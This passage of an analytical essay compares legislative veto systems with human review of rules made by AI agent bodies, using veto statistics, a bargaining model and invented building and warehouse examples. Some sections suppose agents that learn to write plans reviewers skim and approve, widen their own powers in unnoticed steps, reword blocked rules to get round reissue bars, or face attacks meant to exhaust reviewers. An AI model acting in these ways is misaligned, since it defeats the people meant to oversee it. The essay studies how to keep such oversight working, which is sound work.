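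An independent verifier would enforce both tiers, running a simulation of the building and checking every command before it reached any equipment. In Ghoroghi's invented example, the grid's agent asks an office building at 13:20 on a summer day to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts that afternoon, and needs an answer within sixty seconds. The building operator's agent offers a larger cut by cooling the building less. The tenants' agent agrees to raise the normal limit from 26 to 27 degrees, which it has authority to do for compensated events.

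The verifier predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floors, with a margin of error of one degree. It refuses the command because the temperature could reach 28.5. The operator's agent then offers a smaller cut and proposes to cool the building in advance. The new prediction is 26.9 degrees, or 27.9 with the margin, and the verifier accepts. Within 47 seconds of the request, the agents have changed a rule and agreed on a plan without any human taking part.

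This resembles delegated legislation more closely than any of the experiments does. People approve the outer limits, agents make rules inside them, and a separate verifier checks that the rules stay within the limits without judging whether they are wise. Unlike Westminster's technical committee, the verifier can stop what it objects to. People could read the log afterwards, including the refused plan, the tenants' consent, the forecasts and the measured result. An operator could appeal a refusal to an audit body, where humans would decide.

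The weak points are in the parts that involve people. Ghoroghi does not specify who would approve a change to an entrenched rule, how long they would have or what they would see. Tenants may not have chosen the agent that agreed to 27 degrees for them, and he accepts that they need ways to consent, object and leave. The verifier can also be wrong. He calls the one-degree margin illustrative and says real margins are often larger. With a margin of 1.2 degrees, the second plan would have failed too. He wants researchers to settle who oversees the verifier before anyone uses it in an occupied building.

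### Regulations that officials draft with AI

In the nearest real practice, officials ask a language model, rather than a group of agents, for a draft, and a government agency remains responsible for adopting the rule. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a reprint of an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues "We want good enough", according to notes of the meeting, and said that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in thirty days.

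The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, according to one of its staff, but had not published it when the report appeared in February. It is not clear whether any agency has since adopted a rule drafted with AI.

An agency that used AI to draft a regulation would still generally have to publish a proposal, take public comments and justify the final rule in detail, and courts could still strike down an arbitrary rule (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). Ascher worries that officials expected AI to do 80% to 90% of the work, which would leave staff to proofread it. By July, concern was growing that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend (Newhouse, 2026, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*). Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions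 associated with AI (SEJ, 2026, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*).

An official has to adopt each rule, so human ratification here is formally complete. That official would see a document much like any other regulation, possibly hundreds of pages long, with a preamble that sets out the agency's reasons. One staff member recalled a presenter at the department saying that most of what goes into these preambles is "word salad" that Gemini could produce. But courts look for an agency's reasons in the text it publishes. If a model wrote the reasons after officials had chosen the result, neither the person signing the rule nor a member of Congress reviewing it could easily tell from the preamble.

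## Why vetoes are rare, and what a low count shows

Nobody has yet counted how often people veto rules that AI agents write, so the figures on vetoes come from legislatures. Every legislature with a count of its vetoes lets nearly all rules through.

| System | If nobody acts | Who can block | Votes needed | Power to amend | Reissue bar | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, negative procedure | Rule stands | Either House | Simple majority | None, with rare exceptions | None | About 1 in 18,000 |
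| UK, affirmative procedure | Rule has no lasting effect | Either House | Simple majority | None, with rare exceptions | None | About 1 in 1,200 |
| US legislative vetoes, to 1983 | Action stood | One chamber, both or a committee, depending on the statute | Usually a simple majority | Could sometimes reject part | No general bar | 23 of 115 reorganisation plans; no count for rules |
| US Congressional Review Act | Rule stands | Both chambers and the president | Simple majorities, or two-thirds of each chamber if the president refuses | None | Permanent, unless a new law lifts it | About 1 in 2,100 |
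| Wisconsin's joint committee, to 2025 | Rule stood | Ten-member committee | Majority of those present, as few as four | Used at least once | New law needed after an indefinite objection | No count |
| Australia | Rule stands, but falls if a motion against it stays unresolved for 15 sitting days | Either chamber | Simple majority | Can strike out single provisions | Six months | About 1 in 370 in the Senate |
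| EU delegated acts | Rule takes effect when the window closes | Parliament or Council | 361 of 720 MEPs, or 20 of 27 governments with 65% of the population | None | None | About 1 in 70 |

The Australian rate is higher than the minimum of one in 1,200 from the examples in the Senate's manual, because the manual leaves out most cases. The Australian Senate's *Notices of motion for disallowance 1991–2011* records 72 motions that senators passed and eight instruments that fell because time ran out. A later table from the Australian Senate (2018) adds 32 motions up to June 2018. The rate is based on an assumed 1,500 or so disallowable instruments a year throughout, roughly the recent number.

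Most delegated rules have no opponents, and this alone keeps veto rates low. The success rate of formal challenges is a fairer measure. In Australia, senators gave 878 notices against instruments from 1991 to 2011, and 80 instruments fell, or about one for every eleven notices. The European Parliament blocked six of the 33 acts that its members challenged up to April 2017. Balla, Dooling and Pérez of George Washington University counted 211 resolutions under the Congressional Review Act between 1996 and 2020, of which 17 became law, although several resolutions can target the same rule. In the House of Commons, MPs tabled 82 prayers (motions against an instrument) between July 2017 and July 2025, and none succeeded.

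### Neglect and restraint

Reviewers may rarely block rules because they neglect their power to do so. Kaeding, drawing on American research, argues that blocking a rule takes collective effort from people who get little reward for it. Balla and colleagues describe a similar problem inside political parties, where every member benefits from the party's good record and so would rather leave the work to someone else.

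*Congressional Control of Administrative Regulation* (Bruff and Gellhorn, 1977), a study of five programmes whose rules Congress could veto in the 1970s, gives direct evidence that review is a burden. Committees were sometimes too busy with bills to review rules that might have been controversial, and negotiating over a rule took more staff time than much legislation did.

The other explanation is that the rule-maker publishes a milder rule, or none, because it expects the reviewer to block the one it wanted. This restraint is called anticipated reactions. Balla and colleagues use an older phrase, the "second face of power", for power that keeps proposals from coming forward. Kaeding borrows the term "latent control" from three American political scientists, and expects the European Commission to be especially susceptible to it. The Commission has a weaker democratic mandate than Parliament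 and must keep sending Parliament new acts, so it has good reason to avoid open conflict.

Kaeding's own test does not distinguish between these explanations. He correctly predicted that the EU's institutions would rarely use their vetoes, but he gave two reasons, the effort of acting and the Commission's readiness to compromise, and either alone would produce a low count. *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (Kaeding and Stack, 2016) is right not to treat the rarity of vetoes as proof that the EU's reform failed, but that rarity doesn't prove that the reform worked either.

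### A worked example

Suppose a food minister and a chamber of parliament disagree about how strict a sugar-label rule should be. On a scale from 0 (no label) to 1 (the strictest label), the minister wants 1 and the chamber wants 0. Each loses the square of the distance between the rule and what it wants, so each loses 0.25 if the rule is set at 0.5. If the chamber blocks the rule, strictness stays at 0. The chamber notices a rule with probability *p*. When it blocks one, it loses *k*, in the same units, in time and political trouble.

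A chamber that notices a rule of strictness *x* loses *x*² if it lets the rule stand and *k* if it blocks the rule. It therefore blocks the rule only if *x*² is greater than *k*, and the minister knows this.

If *k* is 0.09, the chamber will accept any rule up to 0.3, since 0.3² is 0.09. A minister who chooses 0.3 avoids a veto and loses 0.7², or 0.49. A stricter rule survives only if the chamber misses it, so a minister who takes that risk may as well choose 1. That minister loses 1 if the chamber notices and nothing if it doesn't, for an average loss of *p*. The minister therefore chooses 0.3 when *p* is above 0.49 and 1 when it is below. At exactly 0.49 the two choices are equally good, and the table assumes the minister chooses 0.3.

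| Chamber | *k* | *p* | Rule the minister chooses | Share blocked | Chamber's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, and blocking is cheap | 0.09 | 0.49 or more | 0.3 | None | 0.09 |
| Blocking costs too much | Above 1 | Any | 1 | None | 1 |
| Inattentive, and blocking is cheap | 0.09 | 0.2 | 1 | One in five | 0.82 |

The attentive chamber and the chamber that finds blocking too burdensome both block no rules, but shops print a mild label in one country and the strictest label in the other. A chamber that never read any rules would also block none. The inattentive chamber looks the most active because it blocks one rule in five, but its average loss is nine times that of the attentive chamber.

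Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, review a family of similar models, mostly about bills that a president can veto. In the basic model, each side knows exactly what the other will accept, so the president never vetoes anything, yet Congress moves its bills towards what he wants. They conclude that it is "impossible to infer anything about the extent of veto power" from how often presidents use it.

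Cameron and McCarty attribute the vetoes that do occur to uncertainty. A proposer who is unsure what the other side will accept sometimes asks for too much, if the two sides want different enough things. That probably explains why Congress rejected 23 of the 115 plans to reorganise the government. Members were likely to notice those plans, so it is more likely that presidents misjudged what members would accept than that they hoped to slip the plans through.

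Some results assume that blocking a rule leaves policy where the chamber wants it. If the minister were content with the existing law, the threat of a block would have little effect. And if the minister could remake a blocked rule at once, an inattentive chamber would soon let it through. With *p* at 0.2, a strict rule would get past the chamber within two attempts 96% of the time. Cameron and McCarty report that when both sides are fully informed and a veto has no downside for the side using it, letting the proposer try again changes neither the offers nor the outcome. A bar on reissuing blocked rules therefore matters most where reviewers miss things or where each block has a large downside for them.

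### Evidence that can tell them apart

How rule-makers respond to the threat of a veto is a better test of its influence than the number of vetoes. Withdrawn drafts, promises to amend and rules that change after a complaint are all signs that the threat works. They still understate its influence, because a minister who gives way before publishing a draft has nothing to withdraw. It also helps to compare rules before and after the ministers' own party gains control of the reviewing chamber. The rules should become bolder if ministers had been holding back, but stay much the same if the chamber had been neglecting its power.

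Cameron and McCarty suggest counting how often a measure passes despite the other side's opposition, which should happen less often where that side has a veto. This count shows an effect that a count of vetoes misses, but it requires a record of what the reviewer opposed.

The best evidence of restraint comes from Congress in the 1970s, because Bruff and Gellhorn interviewed officials and congressional staff and traced successive versions of the rules. Agencies bargained with committees in all five programmes. The energy agency drafted one oil rule partly to satisfy small refiners with influence in Congress. The Federal Election Commission proposed a rule requiring candidates to send it their spending reports before Congress saw them. The House vetoed it in October 1975, and by December the Commission had submitted a version that let Congress have the reports first. Before the Commission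 submitted its next full set of rules, its staff met congressional staff and adopted some of their changes.

The General Services Administration, by contrast, made only limited concessions on its rules for public access to Richard Nixon's papers and tapes, and Congress vetoed three sets of them. Bruff and Gellhorn explain that the agency wanted less public access than Congress did, so it had no strong desire to see a modified rule take effect. Congress was closely watching the subjects of all five programmes, so they show that agencies can hold back, but not that they did so on the thousands of rules that nobody in Congress was reading. *The congressional veto* (Gilmour, 1982) also found that vetoes had considerable effects, delaying agencies' decisions and moving power to more than 200 congressional committees and subcommittees.

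Under the Congressional Review Act, a president normally protects his own agencies' rules, so a low count of blocked rules in the middle of a presidency mostly reflects how hard it is to block one. Some agencies still gave way. In 1998 members introduced resolutions against a rule on home health care agencies, and the Health Care Financing Administration suspended it shortly afterwards, although President Clinton could have vetoed any resolution. Balla and colleagues report that the National Association for Home Care said getting this concession without the resolutions "would have been much harder". Biden's officials also anticipated the Act, but by finishing their main rules early, which protects a rule from Congress without making it milder.

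Congress has other ways to stop a rule, which may explain some of the restraint. Balla and colleagues cite a count of 105 clauses in spending bills over twenty years that barred agencies from taking particular regulatory actions. *Congress and Administrative Policymaking* (Acs 2019) uses the right kind of test for congressional influence. Without relying on actual vetoes, it compares a model in which Congress can veto an agency's action with one in which it can't. According to a summary on PoliSciData, a companion site for political science textbooks, the paper found consistent evidence of congressional veto power, even over actions that the president endorses. If the finding holds, agencies take account of Congress even when the president would protect them, probably because Congress controls their budgets.

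Australia's Howard government had a Senate majority from July 2005 until it lost office in December 2007. In 2006 and 2007 senators gave 81 notices against instruments and the Senate disallowed none of them, the only two years in a row without a disallowance between 1991 and 2018. Senators were still objecting, so a lack of attention can't explain the zero. They lost because the government had enough votes to defeat them. There were more notices per year in 2006 and 2007 than in 2002 to 2004, but this is only weak evidence that ministers wrote bolder rules, because the figures include the scrutiny committee's protective notices on technical points. In 2014, under a new government that did not control the Senate, senators passed 14 disallowance motions, compared with six in the previous four years combined.

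Senators withdrew about two-thirds of the notices they gave between 1991 and 2011, some of them after concessions. The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation says it withdraws the vast majority of its own notices after a satisfactory reply from the minister or agency. But a reply may only clear up a misunderstanding, and other senators may withdraw a motion because they lack the votes. In February 2025 the committee's chair withdrew a notice against some parking rules three days after giving it, according to Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance alert 2025* (2025), which does not record the reason. Ministers' promises are firmer evidence than withdrawals, but few of them change a rule, so the committee's threat seems mainly to improve explanations.

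In the EU, there are clear signs that the Commission holds back, but no count of how often. MEPs and governments win concessions from it before any vote, but mostly in private. The Commission often goes ahead with implementing acts despite MEPs' objections because MEPs cannot veto them, as Cameron and McCarty would predict. But many of those objections concern genetically modified crops, so these cases are not fully comparable with delegated acts.

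In the UK, the evidence mostly suggests that vetoes are rare because MPs can't easily use the power. If ministers had feared annulment, they should have been most careful from 2017 to 2019, when they had no majority. MPs tabled more prayers in that session than in any later one, so ministers evidently did not avoid rules that MPs disliked. Ministers control the timetable, so the Commons resembles the chamber with *k* above 1 in the worked example. The affirmative procedure gives ministers more reason to hold back, and they dropped the hunting order in 2015 when they seemed likely to lose. When the Lords vote to regret a rule, peers have noticed it and dislike it but choose not to block it, so these votes show neither neglect by peers nor restraint by ministers.

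Wisconsin may offer a cleaner test, because its courts removed the veto while the governor stayed the same. Agencies had already written the rules they sent for publication after the 2025 ruling, so those rules are evidence that the veto delayed rules, not that it led agencies to write milder ones. Testing for milder rules would require comparing proposals drafted before the ruling with those drafted after it. A change of governor will complicate that comparison from January 2027.

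### What goes with use

Reviewers use their veto more when the rule-maker does not control them. The European Parliament, the Council and the Australian Senate have the highest veto rates in the table. The UK House of Commons and New Zealand's House, where governments usually command a majority, have rates near zero. Governments don't control the House of Lords, but it is an exception because peers usually defer to them.

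Forcing a decision helps an independent reviewer. In Australia, seven instruments lost legal force in 1992 alone because the government let the deadline pass. New Zealand's record suggests that a deadline achieves little on its own. The UK's affirmative procedure always requires a vote, but since 1978 only the Lords have refused approval in ordinary cases.

How hard it is to block a rule also matters, though the evidence is less clear. Wisconsin's committee could block a rule easily and held up two for years, while Congress has never overridden a president's veto of a resolution under the Congressional Review Act. But the European Parliament needs a majority of all its members and still blocks a larger share of rules than the Australian Senate, which needs only a majority of those voting. Because there are so few systems and the three features overlap, nobody can say exactly how much each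 one contributes.

More frequent vetoes do not always leave the reviewer better off. In the worked example, if the chamber notices 60% of rules and *k* is 0.09, the minister settles for 0.3 and the chamber loses 0.09. If blocking becomes much easier, with *k* at 0.01, the chamber will no longer tolerate any rule above 0.1. The minister would lose 0.81 by accepting that limit but only 0.6 on average by gambling that a rule at 1 will go unnoticed, so the minister proposes 1. The chamber then blocks three rules in five, but the strictest label gets through the rest of the time, and the chamber's average loss rises to about 0.41.

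The chamber would do better to announce that it will accept 0.3 and keep its word. Legislators have tried something like this. New Jersey's chambers must explain their objection before they can block a rule. Two of the Senate committees that Bruff and Gellhorn studied printed wording that they would accept. The Federal Election Commission moved towards the wording it was offered, though it kept some of the spending limits that senators disliked. The General Services Administration adopted little of the wording it was offered and had its next set of rules vetoed.

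## What carries over to human ratification of agent-made rules

British ministers laid 904 negative instruments over the sixteen months of the 2019–21 session, too many for MPs to follow. The agents in Niranjani and colleagues' games could change their rules every ten turns, and an agent body that voted only once an hour would vote 960 times in a forty-day review window. A reviewer who finished reading a rule on the tenth day might find that the agents had replaced it on the first. A window that counted only sitting days would be worse, because the agents would keep making rules during the summer recess.

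The operator (the company or person running the agents) could freeze each rule until its review window closes. Australia's short bans on remaking an instrument have a similar effect. Freezing would give reviewers time to read a rule before it changes, but it would not reduce the number of rules they have to read.

Software companies already have this problem with code. A programmer submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its staff to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review.

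In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from people running fleets of agents. AI probably explains only part of that gap, since people reviewed about 50% of the fleet operators' pull requests in early 2024, before such agents were in use. Automated review may not relieve people much. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up.

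### An invented example: 500 rules a week

Suppose agents running a company's warehouses make 500 rules a week, and the company pays for 30 hours of human review a week (these numbers are invented). A full review takes 15 minutes, so the reviewers can review 120 rules. If they first spend two minutes sifting each rule, that takes 1,000 of their 1,800 minutes and leaves time for 53 full reviews.

| | No sift | Two-minute sift |
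|---|---|---|
| Read in full | 120 | 53 |
| Seen for two minutes only | 0 | 447 |
| Seen by nobody | 380 | 0 |
| The rest under an objection window | 380 rules bind the agents unread | 447 rules bind the agents after a brief look |
| The rest under an approval requirement | 380 rules wait, and 1,520 after four weeks | 447 rules wait, and 1,788 after four weeks |

Under the approval requirement, the queue never shrinks. Without a sift, it would reach nearly 20,000 rules in a year, and long before then someone would ask the reviewers to approve rules in batches. Batch approval would be worse than an objection window because the rules would go unread either way, but the record would show that a person had approved them.

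If 10 of the 500 rules would do harm, and a full review always reveals it, reviewers who read 120 rules at random would find 2.4 of the harmful ones on average. The sift does better only if a two-minute look picks out more than 24% of the harmful rules. The Brexit sift suggests that people can do this, though each committee missed rules that the other wanted debated, and both had far longer than two minutes.

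The company also has simpler choices. It could have people read all 500 rules in full, which would take 125 hours a week, or four full-time reviewers. At 5,000 rules a week, it would need more than thirty. The company could instead limit the agents to 120 rules a week, though they might then pack several changes into each one, as Brendan Carr feared American agencies would.

### Who pays when a reviewer says no

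Much of a legislature's influence probably comes from rule-makers who write milder rules to avoid a veto. A minister who loses a vote loses time and reputation, and the European Commission has to return to Parliament with its next act. An agent whose rule is blocked may lose nothing that affects its behaviour, and it can write another within seconds. In the model of the minister and the chamber, a rule-maker that can try again without losing anything has little reason to begin with a mild rule. So if reviewers block few of an agent body's rules, they can't assume that the others were mild.

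Training might teach agents restraint, but it could also teach them to write plans that reviewers approve without reading closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which developers treat human approvals as a sign of success when they retrain a system, tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, and the system learns to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim. Agents trained this way would anticipate what reviewers fail to read, whereas a cautious minister anticipates their objections.

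One reply is to make a person pay. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system for agents with many owners. Each owner puts up a deposit, and a panel of at least five people, none of whom owns a participating agent, can take some of the deposit or freeze the agent. This should make owners more careful. But a bad rule passes by the votes of many agents, so it is hard to say who should lose their deposit, and a company that owned all the agents would be fining itself. The paper's experimental design uses a program in place of the panel, so it can't show whether people would use these powers.

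A simpler penalty is to take away the fast route. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated checker that replaces the user's approvals in the company's coding agent. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user has to approve actions again. After reviewers had blocked three of an agent body's rules, an operator could require approval for its next fifty. This would protect people even if the agents didn't mind losing the fast route. The penalty would have to come from outside, since none of the groups that voted on their own rules in 2026 adopted a rule to punish members who gave too little.

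Agencies also answer to the courts. A shop fined under an unlawful sugar rule can ask a judge to strike the rule down. A warehouse worker might be able to sue the company for harm, but the judge would rule on the company's conduct and would have no reason to check whether the agents had kept within their powers. For buildings, Ghoroghi proposes a partial substitute for the courts. An audit body would hear appeals, with the verifier's record of past errors as evidence, and anyone the verifier wrongly refused would receive compensation. But the operator would probably choose and pay the auditors unless a law or contract prevented it. Without appeals, nobody will catch what the reviewer misses, which is a reason to require approval for the most serious rules.

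### Explanations, and rules that nobody wrote down

Legislators also depend on the rule-maker to explain its rules, but they hear from other people, as peers did about the Northern Ireland instrument. Perhaps nobody will write in about a warehouse rule, particularly if it binds only other agents, so the reviewers will ask the agents what it does. Mitchell and colleagues point out that explanations can be wrong and that people who see a recommendation first are more likely to agree with it. They suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, and that auditors compare agents' summaries with the raw logs of the agents' actions. Both remedies are sensible, but they take up some of the 15 minutes.

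The text of a rule may also not show people what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A rule that agents "shall use the current supplier list" has the same problem, because ratifying it also approves whatever the list contains next week.

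If the agents write a rule as code, the reviewer can run it on last month's orders and see which decisions would have changed. No committee could have tested a rule on sugar labels this way. But one month's orders may not be representative, and a rule that works in quiet weeks may fail in December.

Some rules never become a text that anyone could review. They may be in the instructions an operator gives each agent, in a program, or only in the agents' habits. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that groups of agents develop shared conventions and strong collective biases even when no single agent is biased. If every warehouse agent began to favour the suppliers that answered fastest, small suppliers would suffer as much as under a written rule, but a reviewer would have no text to examine.

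For instructions and code, Ghoroghi proposes keeping every rule under version control, which records each change and who made it, so that nobody can alter a rule silently. Version control doesn't cover habits. For those, reviewers could have the right that members of Congress used against the land plans, to ask an independent body whether something that nobody submitted is a rule. The danger, as the California waivers show, is that whoever decides what counts as a rule gains a great deal of power.

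### Freer vetoes and cheaper reversals

*Chadha* limits how Congress can change the law, so it does not bind a private company that runs agents. The company can let one person or a small committee block a rule. It can also let them strike out a single clause or rewrite the text, which British MPs can almost never do. The House voted carelessly on Chadha, and a company can avoid the same mistake by requiring whoever blocks a rule to have its text and give a written reason.

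An operator may also be able to undo a rule more easily than a legislature can, because the operator can often restore the previous version in minutes. This favours objection windows. But restoring the old rule doesn't recall a payment or an email the agents sent under the new one. If agents make 500 rules a week, they will also have made 2,000 newer rules after four weeks, some of which may depend on the one the reviewer wants to remove.

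Reversals are routine in software. At the company that doubled its output, each developer made 1.8 times as many changes as before, but reversals rose by a factor of only 1.4. The changes may have been no worse than before, or people may have noticed fewer faults because they read fewer of the changes. The figures don't show which, just as a low number of vetoes doesn't show whether a legislature is satisfied or inattentive.

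Ghoroghi's building is an example of how to choose between the defaults. The verifier enforces the absolute temperature limit in advance, because overheating causes immediate harm to people who can't renegotiate. It checks the building's carbon account against meter readings afterward, because one afternoon's emissions are small and hard to predict. An operator could similarly choose a default for each rule by how hard it would be to undo what the agents did under it.

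### Approval for rules that widen the agents' powers

Rules about the agents' own powers need stricter review, because a body that can extend its authority can escape every other limit. The 2018 Brexit Act required a vote on rules that created or changed a power to legislate, whatever the minister preferred. Ruan and Zhang similarly let agents set budgets and deadlines for the work, while people set the standards that the system uses to judge the agents. An agent body could need human approval for any rule that widens its own powers, with an objection window for the rest. If 40 of the 500 warehouse rules widened the body's powers, approving them would take 40 of the 53 full reviews and leave 13 for the other 460 rules.

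The main objection is that somebody has to recognise these rules, and a body can widen its powers in steps too small to notice. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a language model on a similar task, sorting software tools by what they could do so that users could forbid a whole category. The model missed 14% of the tools in a forbidden category. When it referred doubtful cases to a person, the share of forbidden tools that could run without review fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. A concrete list would help, requiring approval for any rule that changed a spending limit, access to a system, the body's membership or the review procedure, however small the change.

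Approval also protects people less than it seems to. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these excess actions. Another group set standing rules beforehand and chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the excess actions. The excess actions were mild (one was a call to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed), so the figures probably overstate people's carelessness. They still show that people put off decisions when they can and then tend to approve.

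In a harsher test, Anthropic swapped a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session for each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting a replacement for these prompts, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, but neither fact easily explains the decline within a session. The company also reports that its users refuse 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. A rule resembles a plan more than a single command, so reviewers might judge 40 rules a week quite well but approve 500 with little scrutiny.

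Experienced users seem to move towards an objection window on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically than beginners do, but also interrupt their agents more often.

### Expiry, clocks and forced decisions

Old rules can become harmful when circumstances change, as the fixed rules did in the public goods game. An operator could make every agent-made rule expire after, say, twelve weeks unless a person renewed it. But the reviewers would soon face up to 500 renewals a week as well as 500 new rules, and they would be tempted to approve all the renewals together, as Idaho's legislature usually did. If they then missed the deadline, every rule in the batch would lapse at once. The operator could reduce the danger by letting rules that the agents had not used lapse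 without review, and by writing in advance the basic rules that apply when others expire.

A review period is of little use if the reviewer doesn't know it has started. American agencies often can't tell when Congress has "received" a rule, and a review system for agents' rules should avoid the same uncertainty. The period could start only when a named person confirms that they have the complete text, including every list or program it refers to. But if a rule had no force until then, a slow reviewer could hold it up without giving a reason, and the review period would in effect be an approval requirement. This matters less for rules that are easy to undo, because they could take effect at once and a late confirmation would only give the reviewer longer to object.

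An operator could also copy Australia's best device, under which one reviewer's notice against a rule would end it unless the others settled the matter in time. One stubborn reviewer could swamp the others with notices. If each decision took three people half an hour, twenty notices would use up the whole 30 hours. A weekly limit on notices would prevent this. New Zealand's experience suggests a more serious problem, that the device achieves little where the rule-maker's allies hold the majority. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee a system if they benefit from the output they approve. Managers whose targets depend on the warehouse agents should therefore not sit on the panel.

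### Sorting and checking the rest

Agents, like ministers with their Brexit rules, shouldn't decide alone which of their own rules deserve attention, but human sorting took 1,000 of the 1,800 minutes in the warehouse example. A separate AI system could do the sorting instead. Anthropic's checker stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the test that people did badly on. If a sorter caught harmful rules at the same rate and flagged no more than 120 rules a week, the reviewers would read about nine of the ten harmful ones.

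That is optimistic, because a harmful rule is harder to recognise than a dangerous command. A sorter built on the same model as the agents may also share their blind spots, and people who want a bad rule to pass will study how to get it through. The Singapore Consensus reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to exhaust human reviewers. Reviewers should therefore include a random sample of what the sorter lets through, perhaps 20 of the 120 rules they have time to read.

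An operator can also test its reviewers in a way no legislature could, by submitting a deliberately bad rule for review and making sure it never takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in this way. The results would show how often reviewers notice a bad rule, which a count of vetoes can't show. They also warn that employers may turn such monitoring into surveillance of staff, and that people may learn to pass the test without reading the rules more carefully.

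A program can check every rule against fixed criteria. Ruan and Zhang's system tests each rule's budget, whether agents have the skills it calls for, whether it keeps those who make rules separate from those who carry them out, and whether its tasks fit together. They conclude that unconstitutional rules become "impossible, not merely punishable". Their conclusion holds at most for the four things the program tests. A rule that gave warehouse workers no breaks could pass all four, just as a harsh but lawful regulation passes Westminster's technical committee. The check is still worth having because it takes none of the reviewers' time. The operator should record a pass as "within the agents' powers", never as "approved".

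### When a blocked rule comes back

Agents can reword a rule with almost no effort, so a reissue bar that a small change could escape, as in the Australian court-fee case, would not stop them. The bar would have to compare what the rules do, which software makes easier. Suppose reviewers block a rule that lets agents drop any supplier after one late delivery, and the agents then propose to drop any supplier whose punctuality score falls below 99%. The wording is different, but if reviewers run both rules on last month's orders and the new one drops 46 of the 48 suppliers that the blocked one drops, the two are effectively the same rule.

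The main objection is that someone has to choose the cut-off. Reviewers could easily judge an overlap of 46 suppliers, but not one of 25. Agents could also split the blocked rule's effect among several rules, none of which looks like a copy on its own, as Judge Griffin feared the FCC would do with its privacy order. The reviewers would then have to test the whole rulebook, with and without the new rules, against the blocked rule.

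The bar should also be temporary. A permanent one might stop the company from dropping unreliable suppliers long after the original problem was gone, much as the American ban has left agencies unsure what they may write about ergonomics. A one-month bar would span 2,000 proposals at the warehouse, and the reviewers could lift it sooner, as the Australian Senate can. They should also say why they blocked the rule, as New Jersey's legislature must. Otherwise the agents would have to guess what the reviewers would accept, and they could submit new proposals much faster than people can read them.
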